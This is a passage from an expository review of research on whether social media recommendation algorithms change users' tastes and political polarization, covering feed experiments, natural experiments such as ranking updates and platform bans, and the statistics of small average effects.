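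Some participants may have been trying to help the researchers instead of improving their own recommendations. Cen and colleagues reply that participants told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than the group given no information, although their instructions hadn't mentioned the buttons. But participants who want to help may also stop rating songs if they think ratings matter less. The information had no clearly larger effect on people who expected personal recommendations, which surprised the researchers. The effect of telling people to expect personal recommendations is better evidence that they plan ahead, because that instruction didn't suggest which behaviour to change.

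In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real services. Some avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones. During the experiment, one person liked a song he hated because he wanted to hear similar bands. The 47% figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and its estimate had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

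Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a platform gives a random half of its users a new algorithm, and those users press "like" 20% more often than the other half. The algorithm caused the increase, but we don't know why. People may prefer the new recommendations, or, as Cen and colleagues point out, they may like them less and be pressing the button to steer the algorithm towards something better.

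People who have spent years training their feeds may keep choosing that way out of habit, even in a same-menu comparison where researchers tell everyone that their choices won't affect later recommendations.

### Rankings that learn from other readers

On Liu's site, one person's choices didn't affect what anyone else saw. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied news lists in which each reader's choices could change the order for the next. Each list had ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions between far left and far right. In their model, a reader's chance of clicking on an article is:

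probability of clicking ∝ β^(10 − position) × C

C measures how strongly readers with a given political leaning favour articles with a given leaning, and β measures the advantage of a higher position. The researchers estimated both from 432 people who saw the articles in random order. Their estimate of β was 1.09, so an article at the top is about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the same article at the bottom (1.09⁹ ≈ 2.2). About half of the readers on the far left and far right said they would like or share the article they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of other readers.

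Another 1,534 people then used lists that updated after each reader. One version showed everyone the same list and ranked articles by clicks alone. The other kept separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers, based only on what each group did, and counted a click followed by a like or share as 101 clicks. The table shows the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list:

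| Ranking | Far left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same list for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalized, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalized, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the personalized version, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side. Their clicks on centrist articles fell by 15% to 20%.

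Each person chose just one article on each of four topics, so the rankings had almost no chance to change anyone's taste. The model also keeps C fixed, and its simulations produced much the same pattern as the experiment. Readers with extreme views like and share more, which moves the articles they choose up the list, and other readers click on those articles partly because they are near the top. A feed can therefore make people's reading more extreme without changing what anyone wants. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people clicked on, not whether their attitudes changed.

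The 20% figure is less certain than the number of participants suggests, because people who used the same list influenced one another's choices and there were only 24 lists, 12 for each version. The statistical tests nevertheless treated individual clicks as independent. The experiment also introduced personalization and rewards for likes and shares at the same time. Personalization increased polarization more in the simulations, but the researchers didn't test the two features separately with real readers.

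### Filtered news in Germany and the United States

*Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measured attitudes in experiments with 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans. Participants chose and read five news articles about migration, each from a new set of six. For one group, the system recommended articles that people with similar politics had rated highly in an earlier survey. For a second, "balanced" group, half of the recommendations were articles that people with different politics had liked. Both systems also favoured articles like those the participant had already chosen. A control group got random articles.

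The filter had a large effect on what people read. Left-wing Americans chose an average of 4.5 articles that people with similar politics had liked, compared with 1.2 in the control group. Slanted recommendations on Liu's site made a difference of at most half a video.

The researchers measured ideological polarization by how far people's answers to 12 questions about refugees and immigration were from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their estimates imply that, for people at the political centre, the filter increased this distance by 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the US, or about 0.2 SD in each country. The estimated effect was smaller for people with more extreme politics and disappeared towards the ends of the political scale. This difference between moderates and others wasn't statistically significant in either country, so it could be due to chance, though Ludwig and colleagues conclude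 that the filter polarized only moderates.

The filter had no detectable effect on affective polarization. The balanced recommendations reduced it by about 5 points on a 100-point scale among Germans at the political centre, but had no significant effect in the United States. The German result is hard to attribute to the balance, because people could still choose the articles they preferred. Except for right-wing participants, the balanced group read about as many articles liked by people with similar politics as the filtered group did.

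In another German experiment, which side the arguments took mattered more than whether an algorithm selected them. Kelm, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *How algorithmically curated online environments influence users' political polarization*, showed 843 people six arguments about banning plastic packaging and, two months later, six about genetically modified crops. On both issues, people who read arguments for their own side showed more affective polarization than people who read opposing ones. Having an algorithm choose the most convincing arguments for each person didn't significantly widen this gap. But the algorithm was only slightly better than random selection at finding convincing arguments. On packaging, people found an average of 3.4 of its six arguments convincing, compared with 3.3 of six random ones, and on crops the figures were 3.3 and 3.0.

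### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues defend the length of their sessions by comparing them with other experiments. They reviewed a decade of studies in the journal *PNAS* that tested how people responded to materials such as videos or texts, and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some experiments with videos of about a minute have changed people's views on immigration and welfare. So a 23-minute session is long enough to detect some kinds of persuasion, but Liu and colleagues say their design can't identify the effects of watching videos for months or years.

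Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, says in Pavlak (2025), *Research Record*, that estimating long-term effects may require assumptions about how quickly persuasion fades. If each session has the same effect and a constant share of the accumulated effect fades between sessions, then:

long-run effect = effect of one session ÷ share that fades between sessions

Suppose one session a day moves someone 0.005 along the scale from 0 to 1, which is far too little for these experiments to detect. If half of the accumulated effect fades each day, the total never exceeds 0.01. If only 2% fades, the total builds up to 0.25, which equals a full step on every five-point question. A null result after one session is compatible with both outcomes. The 0.25 figure may be too high, because later sessions probably persuade people less once they have heard many of the arguments.

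Researchers could estimate how fast persuasion fades by surveying people again. Liu, Baum and colleagues did so about a week later in their first two experiments, according to an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023). They didn't analyse this second survey because they had found no substantial effects on attitudes immediately after the videos. Ludwig and colleagues did find polarization, but they surveyed people straight after the fifth article, so it may have faded by the next day.

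Liu and colleagues chose the slant themselves, so they could test recommendations more partisan than YouTube's at the time. But their experiments, like the studies of browsing records, may have started too late to detect any effect of participants' earlier years on YouTube.

Larger samples would be hard to get, since Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for such long sessions. They warn that if the effects are smaller than their experiments could detect, researchers may never be able to identify them under controlled conditions. Bringing the same people back repeatedly might be more useful, because the effects would have time to accumulate. The site could then offer everyone the same menu on the last day.

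*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a way to do this without paying people to visit an unfamiliar site. On an open network such as Bluesky, researchers can replace the recommendation algorithm while participants keep reading live posts. Such an experiment could last as long as participants wanted to use the network, but researchers would again have to separate any change in taste from the effect of the accounts people follow.

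## Ranking changes, outages and bans as natural experiments

Experiments reach only people who agree to take part, but companies and governments sometimes change what tens of millions of people see without asking them. For example, Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018, and Brazil blocked X for 39 days in 2024. Such an event is a natural experiment if it changes exposure for some people but not for comparable others. Unlike in experiments where researchers switch people's feeds, nobody is assigned at random, so most of the work is finding a fair comparison.

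### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a video platform introduces a new ranking in Germany at the start of April but keeps the old one in Austria. In March and again in June, researchers offer people in both countries the same menu and record what share of their choices are combat clips:

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 30% | 36% | +6 |
| Austria | 28% | 31% | +3 |

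A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one country's change from the other's, which gives an effect of 3 percentage points. This removes any lasting difference between the countries and anything that raised interest in combat equally in both, such as a famous fight in May.

The estimate is right only if German and Austrian choices would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking. Researchers can partly check this with an event study, which tracks the gap between the groups over time. Here are two possible histories of the gap, in percentage points:

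| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady before the change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Already growing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both histories fit the first table. In the first, the gap starts to grow when the ranking changes. In the second, it was already growing at the same speed, so the new ranking probably did nothing. A steady gap before the change supports the view that the ranking caused the growth, but another event in April that affected only Germany could also explain it.

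Researchers must also assume that the event affects people only through what the platform shows them. If the platform launched its new ranking alongside a German advertising campaign about boxing, the estimate would include the campaign's effect.

### Facebook's 2018 update

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that it predicted people would share and discuss, especially with friends, over posts that they would only read. It called the change "Meaningful Social Interactions". Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, studied the effect on 35 large news outlets, using Meta's monthly counts of how often people saw and shared each article between January 2017 and January 2019. The data cover about 242 billion views and group users by their politics, from very left-wing to very right-wing.

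Shaw first checked whether the update had changed how news travelled. He estimated how much a share by one political group raised later views in each of the others. After January 2018, shares reached politically similar people far more than dissimilar ones. Shaw says this tendency roughly doubled, but his estimate, a difference in logarithms of 1.17, would mean it more than tripled.

People's sharing also became more partisan. Among users who saw an article from a left-wing outlet, left-wing users became more likely to share it relative to right-wing users, and the reverse was true for right-wing outlets. But the news in people's feeds did not match their politics more closely than before. Shaw suggests this was because the update also reduced posts from outlets users had chosen to follow.

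Shaw argues that the update "reveals latent political attitudes rather than shifting them", although his analysis allowed for how often people saw each outlet, so the result could look like a change in taste. In his account, once Facebook showed people's shares mainly to those who agreed with them, they could expect more approval and fewer objections, so they shared partisan articles they might previously have kept to themselves. If he is right, the update affected people partly by changing who saw their posts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of what they saw.

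The data can't confirm that attitudes stayed the same. Shaw's model assumes fixed beliefs, and each user stays in one political group throughout Meta's data, so nobody could appear to change sides. Shaw points out that feeds had not become more like-minded, but people might still have found an article more persuasive when a friend shared it.

Better targeting could also explain the result. Suppose one conservative in five shares 10% of the Fox News articles she sees, and the others share 1%. If Facebook shows the articles to all of them equally, they share 2.8% of what they see. If the first group starts getting half of the views, the figure rises to 5.5%, although nobody has become more likely to share an article they see. A ranking that favours posts people are likely to share would tend to have this effect, and researchers can't detect it from counts for whole political groups.

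Shaw's evidence that the update changed which outlets did well is stronger. Shares rose by roughly a fifth on average for less reliable outlets and fell by about as much for more reliable ones. The two groups had followed similar trends until the update, and visits to their websites showed no similar change. Facebook also began favouring "trusted" sources at the same time, but Shaw argues that this second change was aimed at fringe outlets, not the large ones he studied.

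### Did the update change attitudes?

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) looked for a change in attitudes using Italian opinion polls from June 2017 to June 2018. The polls had no questions about Facebook, so the researchers compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't.

Before the update, 36% of respondents placed themselves further from the centre than centre-left or centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more in the internet group, and affective polarization rose by about 0.12 SD more. (The paper's text gives 0.9, but its table shows an effect of 0.067 on a measure with an SD of 0.57.) The researchers also report evidence from American surveys of growing extremism among Facebook users.

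In Italy, the two groups' ideological positions had followed similar trends before January 2018, and a clear gap opened about three months later. But Italy also held a general election that March. The results held when the researchers excluded January to March, but the election result may still have provoked stronger reactions among people who follow politics online than among those who watch it on television. The polls also interviewed different people before and after the update, so some of the change could have come from people with strong views turning to the internet for political news.

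The update may also have changed what pages published. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, then retrieved 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. In the year after the update, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than a forecast based on earlier years, but the number of political posts was almost exactly as forecast.

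Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts. However, their data include pages' posts whether or not Facebook showed them to anyone, so a more likely explanation is that pages published fewer non-political posts than expected. For example, if pages published 18 political posts but cut their other posts from 82 to 69, the political share would rise from 18% to about 21%. A change in ranking can therefore alter people's feeds both directly and through creators' responses, and an event study will combine the two effects.

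### When nobody knows the date

An event study needs a date, but platforms often change their ranking gradually. In February 2021, for example, Facebook announced it would test showing people less political content. It expanded the tests that August and again in May 2022, applied the change worldwide in July 2022, and tightened it in April 2023. In January 2025, Meta announced it was ending the policy.

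Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, analyzed 7.9 billion reactions, such as likes, to posts by 40 American news organizations. Reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, even though the organizations posted about as often and visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable.

The researchers used a statistical method to find when the pattern of reactions had changed, rather than choosing dates in advance. They found eleven dates and looked for nearby events that might explain them. Only two of the individual falls after February 2021 were statistically significant. One, from 1,793 reactions per post to 1,185, began around 11 April 2022, with a plausible range from mid-March to 22 May. The researchers link this fall to announcements that came later, on 24 May and 24 July. Facebook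 may have changed many people's feeds before announcing it, or something else, such as waning interest in a big news story, may have started the fall.

The researchers' full list contains 399 policy announcements from 2016 to 2025, about one every eight days, so almost any date falls close to an announcement. Zaman and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because the effects of one update can overlap with those of the next.

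The comparison with other pages is more convincing than the match between dates. Talaga and colleagues also tracked 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Before 2021, reactions to these pages' posts followed a similar path to reactions to news, but they then rose by 78% as reactions to news fell. This is good evidence that Facebook reduced the visibility of news in particular.

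When Facebook removes news from a feed, other posts fill the space, so the non-news pages used for comparison may have gained from the same policy. If news reactions fell from 100 to 22 while non-news reactions rose from 100 to 178, news fell 88% relative to the comparison pages. That figure overstates the fall if those pages gained from the removal of news.

None of this shows that people lost interest in news, because reactions are only a proxy for views, and people can't react to posts they don't see. When the policy ended, average reactions to news rose from 633 to 1,193 per post, which suggests that much of the interest had remained. But Donald Trump was returning to the presidency at the same time, which might have raised interest in news anyway. Talaga and colleagues also did not measure attitudes.

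### Blocking a whole platform

Bans have clearer dates. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X on 30 August 2024. The company had refused to remove accounts that the court said were spreading misinformation, and had then failed to name a legal representative. The court lifted the ban on 8 October, after X complied. In *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026) followed 7,471 politically engaged Brazilian users from June to December and estimated their politics from the news sites they linked to.

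Many people evaded the ban, especially right-leaning users, who posted 5.8 times as much as left-leaning users during the ban, after adjusting for each person's usual activity. About 9% of all users never came back, and X in Brazil was still more conservative at the end of the year than before the ban. The researchers call this a "ratchet effect", in which people have less reason to return to a platform that their political allies have left.

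Someone who opened X that November would have found a larger share of right-wing posts than in July, even if nobody in Brazil had changed their mind. Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing users each post once a day, and after the ban the left-wing users post half as often. The right-wing share of posts then rises from 50% to 67%. This changes what the remaining users see, which might later change their views, but the study measured posting, not opinions. Because the ban applied to both sides, comparing them shows how differently they responded, but not how much the ban affected either side.

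In May 2017, Ukraine's government ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, to counter Russian propaganda. Golovchenko's *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* compared users just north of the Crimean border with users in Russian-controlled Crimea, where the ban didn't apply. Activity in the two areas had followed similar trends before the ban.

In a summary on The Journal of Politics blog, Golovchenko reports that at least 90% of users in the blocked area were still logging on a month or more later, probably through software that disguised their location. But they posted much less, and pro-Russian users cut back as much as pro-Ukrainian ones. He concludes that inconvenience mattered more than politics. This isn't true of every ban, since the response in Brazil was partisan.

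Analysts working for NATO later examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles on VKontakte. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019), the number of active users had fallen by two thirds, and those who remained were more closely connected, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine.

The remaining users may have radicalized one another, or moderates may have left. If 100 of 1,000 users are radical and 90 of them are among the 333 who stay, the radical share rises from 10% to 27% without anyone changing. Golovchenko found that pro-Russian users reduced their posting just as much, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but the finding covers only one region and doesn't measure who eventually left. Analysts would have to compare the remaining users' posts with their own earlier ones to settle the question.

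Removing particular channels tests more directly whether people still want the content when its usual source is gone. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, YouTube blocked Russian state media worldwide. Golovchenko, Pedersen and Raaschou-Pedersen (2025), in *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, analysed over 12 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. Activity on the blocked channels stopped, but it increased on other pro-Kremlin channels that had been less visible. Many viewers apparently still wanted this kind of content and went looking for it, though YouTube's recommendations may have helped them find it.

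### The 14 hours without TikTok

On 18 January 2025, TikTok shut down in the United States for about 14 hours because a law was about to ban it. An outage like this can help researchers study habit. If someone opens TikTok at lunch, finds it isn't working and immediately opens Instagram, she probably wanted something to watch more than any particular video. Researchers could also compare people who usually watch during the hours TikTok was down with people who usually watch at other times. If the first group watched less at their usual time over the next few days, missing one session had weakened their routine.

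A 14-hour break is too short for us to learn much about tastes. In Becker and Murphy's theory, past viewing builds up a stock that gradually wears off. At a rate of 0.1 per week, the stock would fall by 0.8% in 14 hours, compared with 43% during 39 days without X. The recommender's stored data and the accounts people follow would also be the same when the app came back. Most people would presumably return to their old viewing, as most shoppers returned to their usual bottled water after a hurricane, and we would learn little from this about whether years of TikTok had shaped what they liked.

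The shutdown wasn't a surprise either. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 about ten days beforehand. On average, respondents thought the ban had a 46% chance of taking effect. Some users may already have started following their favourite creators elsewhere.

### What a ban removes along with the ranking

The same survey shows why the effects of a ban are hard to attribute to an algorithm. Bursztyn and colleagues asked each participant how much she would have to be paid to give up another app for four weeks in three situations: if TikTok stayed available, if she alone had to give up TikTok, and if the government banned TikTok for everyone. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers could hold them to their answers.

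Some people wanted more money to give up Instagram under a TikTok ban than when they alone left TikTok, while others wanted less. The share who wanted more was larger by 25 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for YouTube and 15.5 for Snapchat. When people left TikTok on their own, it made almost no difference to how much they valued Snapchat, which they use mainly for messages. A second survey suggested that people expected a ban to move their friends to Snapchat and creators to YouTube.

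Participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so their tastes had no time to change. They valued Snapchat more in one situation than in another because they expected different people to be using it. If a real ban had lasted and Snapchat use had risen, we could easily have mistaken the increase for a change in taste.

Banning a platform removes its ranking, but it also cuts users off from their friends there, the creators they follow, their own audience and everything else posted on it. It frees up their time and may make them angry with the government. If their politics change afterwards, any of these could be the reason. Even with a perfect comparison group, a study could measure only the combined effect.

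### A rollout that could isolate the ranking

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need an event that changes the order of posts and leaves the rest of the platform alone. Companies create such events whenever they introduce an algorithm in stages. Suppose a platform divides a country's regions into three groups at random and switches them to a new ranking on different dates:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
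|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Old | New | New | New |
| Group 2 | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group 3 | Old | Old | Old | New |

The regions that haven't switched yet serve as the comparison for those that have. Staggering the dates also helps separate the ranking's effects from those of other events. An election in May would affect all three groups in May, whereas an effect of the ranking should appear in each group after its own switch. Using whole regions keeps most friends in the same group. However, some friendships cross the borders, and creators with a national audience may change what they make for everyone.

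Researchers would then measure people's choices on a service that the change didn't affect, such as a broadcaster's website that offers everyone the same new clips. The service must not use data from the platform. Instagram would be a poor place to test a change to Facebook, for example, because Meta runs both and could use data from one to rank posts on the other.

At the end of September, group 1 would have had the new ranking for six months, and group 3 would not have had it at all. A difference in their choices would be good evidence that the ranking had changed what people want, or at least what they know they like. But both rankings would still be running, so some of the difference might reflect what people had watched that morning.

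A second test at the end of December would largely avoid this, because everyone would have the same ranking by then and the groups would differ only in how long they had used it. If group 1 still chose more combat clips than group 3, a passing mood would be an unlikely explanation. But if the ranking has its full effect within three months, group 3 would have caught up, and the groups would choose alike even though the ranking had changed them all. The platform could tell this apart from an effect that had faded by keeping a fourth group of regions on the old ranking throughout.

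## Small average effects and large effects on a few people

Even a well-planned rollout would give researchers an average, and most of the averages in this field are small. The five rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, for example, reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. That figure could describe very different outcomes:

| Who moved | How far each moved | Average | Rise in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
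| Everyone | 0.027 SD | 0.027 SD | None |
| 2.7% of people | 1 SD | 0.027 SD | 2.6% |
| 1% of people | 2.7 SD | 0.027 SD | 7.2% |

The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties averaged 40 points, with a standard deviation of 35. In the first case, everyone's gap shrinks by about a point. In the second, most people don't change, but a few go from clearly preferring their own party to hardly preferring it. In the third, one person in a hundred switches to preferring the other party.

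The last column offers a way to tell these cases apart. If only some people move, scores become more spread out. When a share p of people move by d standard deviations, and who moves has nothing to do with where they started, then:

rise in variance = p × (1 − p) × d²

But the rise in variance is usually too small to detect. The last survey in that experiment had 3,739 responses. If both groups responded at the same rate, about 2,690 came from people with a ranker and 1,050 from the control group. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error on the ratio of the two groups' variances is about 5% (√(2/2,690 + 2/1,050)). A 2.6% rise would be indistinguishable from noise, and researchers would often miss a 7.2% rise too. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, they would need about 16,000 responses if it were 7.2% and about 115,000 if it were 2.6%.

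The calculation also depends on how polarized the people who changed were to begin with. If the 2.7% who became less polarized had started about 0.5 SD more polarized than average, their move towards the middle would cancel the extra spread, and the variance wouldn't change. If they had started 1.5 SD above average, the variance would fall by about 5%.

Large movements in opposite directions would be easier to spot. If 12.7% of people became less polarized by 1 SD and 10% became more polarized by 1 SD, the average would still be 0.027 SD, but the variance would rise by about 23%.

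No sample is large enough to fully reveal a feed's effects on individuals, because researchers never see the same person under both feeds. Suppose half of the control group rate the other party 30 and half rate it 50, and the treated group's ratings are split the same way. The feed may have affected nobody, or it may have raised all the 30s to 50 and lowered all the 50s to 30.

### Looking for the people who moved

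A concentrated effect is easy to detect if researchers know whom it affects. The standard error of the 0.027 SD estimate is 0.012. For a group that makes up 2.7% of the sample, the standard error would be about 0.07, so an effect of 1 SD on that group would be unmistakable. The hard part is choosing the group beforehand and asking the survey questions that identify its members.

Researchers therefore usually compare broad groups, such as men and women, and ideally preregister the comparisons by publishing the list before they see the results. These comparisons are imprecise. If a sample splits evenly into two groups, the difference between the effects in the two groups has twice the standard error of the overall effect. An experiment just large enough to detect its average effect would need four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size between the groups, and sixteen times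 as many to detect a difference half that size.

Without a list of subgroups chosen in advance, researchers can easily find differences that aren't there. If a feed affects everyone equally and they run 20 independent subgroup tests at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Even real differences tend to look too large when researchers report only the ones that reached significance. Corrections for multiple tests reduce false positives but make real differences harder to find.

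Some methods don't require a choice of groups. Quantile effects compare the treated and control groups at points other than the average, such as the median or the score that only 1% of people exceed. If 1% of people became 2.7 SD more polarized, the score exceeded by only 1% would rise by about 0.27 SD, ten times the average effect. With the sample sizes above, the standard error of that estimate would be about 0.16 SD, so a study could easily miss the rise. Quantile effects also can't detect individuals trading places within a group if the group's overall distribution stays the same.

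A causal forest is a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees, each splitting people into groups that seem to respond differently. The method usually picks the splits using one part of the data and estimates the effects using another, which guards against false positives. But it can split people only by traits that researchers recorded, and it needs large samples. Gauthier and colleagues used a related method in their experiment on X, but only to adjust for differences between participants, not to search for people who responded unusually.

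Surveying the same people repeatedly, as in a panel, makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. It doesn't reveal the effect on any one person, because what she wants might have changed without the recommender.

To estimate that, researchers could switch her between two feeds in a random order. Suppose her weekly ratings vary randomly, with an SD of 10 points. After ten weeks with each feed, the difference between her two averages would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. This is precise enough to detect a change of 15 points, but not one of 3. The method also works only if the effect of one feed wears off before the next one starts. If a feed permanently changes what she wants, the change will carry over into her weeks with the other feed, and the comparison will miss much of it.

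### Who moved in the feed experiments

Stray and colleagues' rankers seem to have affected broad groups about equally. Polarization fell by 0.026 SD among Democrats and 0.032 SD among everyone else. It fell by 0.020 SD among men and 0.032 SD among all other participants, and by 0.026 SD among both white and non-white participants. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Other outcomes varied more. Of 24 comparisons across eight outcomes, seven were significant at the 5% level before correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about one. Three of the seven concerned knowledge of the news.

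These differences may not be effects of the rankers, because the statistical model doesn't seem to account for groups that would have changed by different amounts without them. If it compared each party's members with their own control group, the standard error for the party difference in polarization would be about 0.025 SD. Stray and colleagues report 0.013, which is what we would expect if the model assumed that Democrats and Republicans without a ranker changed by the same amount. Each survey asked about different headlines, so if Democrats found the later quizzes easier, the model would count part of their improvement as an effect of the rankers.

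It might be more useful to group people by what they saw before the experiment, as the sleep-reminder study did. Exposure was very uneven in the baseline period, when participants with data for X spent an average of 5.8 minutes a day there but the median was 0.2 minutes. If the effect came mainly from heavy users of X, leaving them out should shrink the average effect. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate stayed at 0.027 SD. It fell to 0.015 SD when they excluded everyone who had used X at all, but that drop could be due to chance. They also planned to compare people by how much political and toxic content they had seen, but left those results for a later paper.

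Piccardi and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with a preregistered list of traits, including party, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. They conclude that the effect was "consistent and bipartisan", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the difference in effect between the parties would have had a standard error of roughly 2 points, so warmth towards the other side could have risen by 0.8 points among Democrats and 4.9 among Republicans without the difference being significant, even before correction.

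The size of the intervention also varied from person to person. The extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each feed, but the median was 22, so a minority of participants experienced a much bigger change than the rest. The researchers also excluded the 27% of candidates whose feeds were less than 5% political, so the average effect on all X users would probably be smaller.

The clearest hint that effects are concentrated in some people comes from a study of X's algorithm. When Gauthier and colleagues split their sample by party, opinions shifted among Republicans and independents but hardly changed among Democrats. The researchers say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. They can measure the effect of switching the algorithm on only among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, so each half of the split contains roughly 600 people.

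They also found that the effect on views of the Trump investigations was larger, and more precisely estimated, for the criticisms that fewer people in the control group agreed with. They infer that the effect was concentrated among loyal Trump supporters, which is plausible because someone who already dislikes the investigations needs less persuasion to call them an attack on people like her. But part of the pattern is automatic, because answers vary less when only 10% of people agree with a statement than when 50% do, which makes any effect easier to measure precisely. And so few Democrats rejected the investigations that a small movement among them would have been very hard to detect with these questions.

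The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats, but the opinions of Republicans and independents were the ones that moved. The share was 9.3% in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, it was 54.2% and 52.4%. If the party difference in opinion change is real, it probably has more to do with how receptive people were than with how much their feeds changed.

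### The motivated fringe

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that most people rarely see false or extremist content, and that the few who see a lot of it usually want to. They think public debate exaggerates both how much of this content the typical user sees and the role of algorithms.

They argue, in part, that large numbers should be judged against the relevant total. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

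Exposure is also very unequal. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts, and in another study 1% accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. According to the paper, persuasion tends to fade quickly, so harm is more likely to build up in people who see such content all the time than in those who see it occasionally.

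To show that demand matters, they point to Parler, a social network popular with the far right that went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. People's total consumption of fringe content didn't detectably fall, because they moved to similar sites. David Rothschild, one of the authors, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites.

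According to Scientific American, the issue of *Nature* that published this argument also carried a commentary in which other researchers called online misinformation an even bigger threat to democracy than people think.

The concentration figures are strong evidence about where exposure occurs, but like the browsing records, they can't show whether earlier recommendations helped create the demand. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that feedback between users and algorithms makes it hard to separate demand from algorithmic influence, and that the problem may have been worse before Facebook and YouTube changed their systems.

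A small fringe can also have high turnover. Suppose 1% of users are heavy consumers of extremist videos at any moment, and they stay in that group for two years on average. Then 0.5% of users enter the group every year, and as many as 5% join it over a decade. A snapshot would look the same if the 1% were always the same people, so researchers would need to follow people for years and record what they saw before joining.

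Later results support the argument better for extremist channels and fake news than for feeds in general. When the Meta experiment cut posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation, attitudes didn't measurably change, which fits the argument well. But ordinary partisan hostility was common in the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, and reducing it did have an average effect. X's algorithm also shifted opinions among active users, though perhaps mainly on one side of politics.

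### How much a small average rules out

Small average effects limit how many people a feed could have changed by a large amount. The confidence interval for the five rankers excludes an average fall in polarization of more than about 0.05 standard deviations (SD), so if the rankers made nobody more polarized, at most about 5% of people became less polarized by 1 SD. On the same assumption, the limit of 0.12 SD from Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment means at most 12% of people moved by 1 SD. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few months of a different ranking transforms a large share of users.

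A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people. The average change is the same whether one person moves 100 points or 100 people move one point each. But 100 people who dislike the other party slightly more may behave as before, while one person who comes to hate it might attack someone.

Surveys of a few thousand people can't rule out rare harms. Suppose a feed leads some users to join a violent group, but none of the 2,700 treated participants in a study does so. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900, because the 95% upper limit when no cases are seen is roughly 3 divided by the number of people. At that rate, about 110,000 of 100 million users would join.

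The people most at risk may also be the least likely to take part. An extremist, for example, might well refuse to let university researchers record their feed. In the five-ranker experiment, about 255,000 people started the screening survey, 91,000 were eligible, 17,000 installed the extension and 9,700 kept it for a week, though many of the participants were heavy users of social media. If susceptible people make up 1% of users but are only a quarter as likely as others to join a study, an effect of 2.7 SD on each of them would appear as an average effect of 0.007 SD in the study instead of 0.027 SD.

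Platforms could do better by counting rare events in their own experiments, which don't depend on volunteers. Suppose a company randomly gives a million users one ranking and a million another, and counts how many in each group start watching channels that it later bans for promoting violence. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, the counts would be about 100 and 200, a difference far too large to be chance, even though the average user's viewing would hardly differ. Budak and colleagues similarly want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest consumers, and to be held accountable for tools such as subscriptions and advertising payments that help extremists reach and profit from an audience.

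### Changing the feed for everyone

All these estimates come from changing some people's feeds while leaving most feeds alone. The effect of changing everyone's could be larger or smaller.

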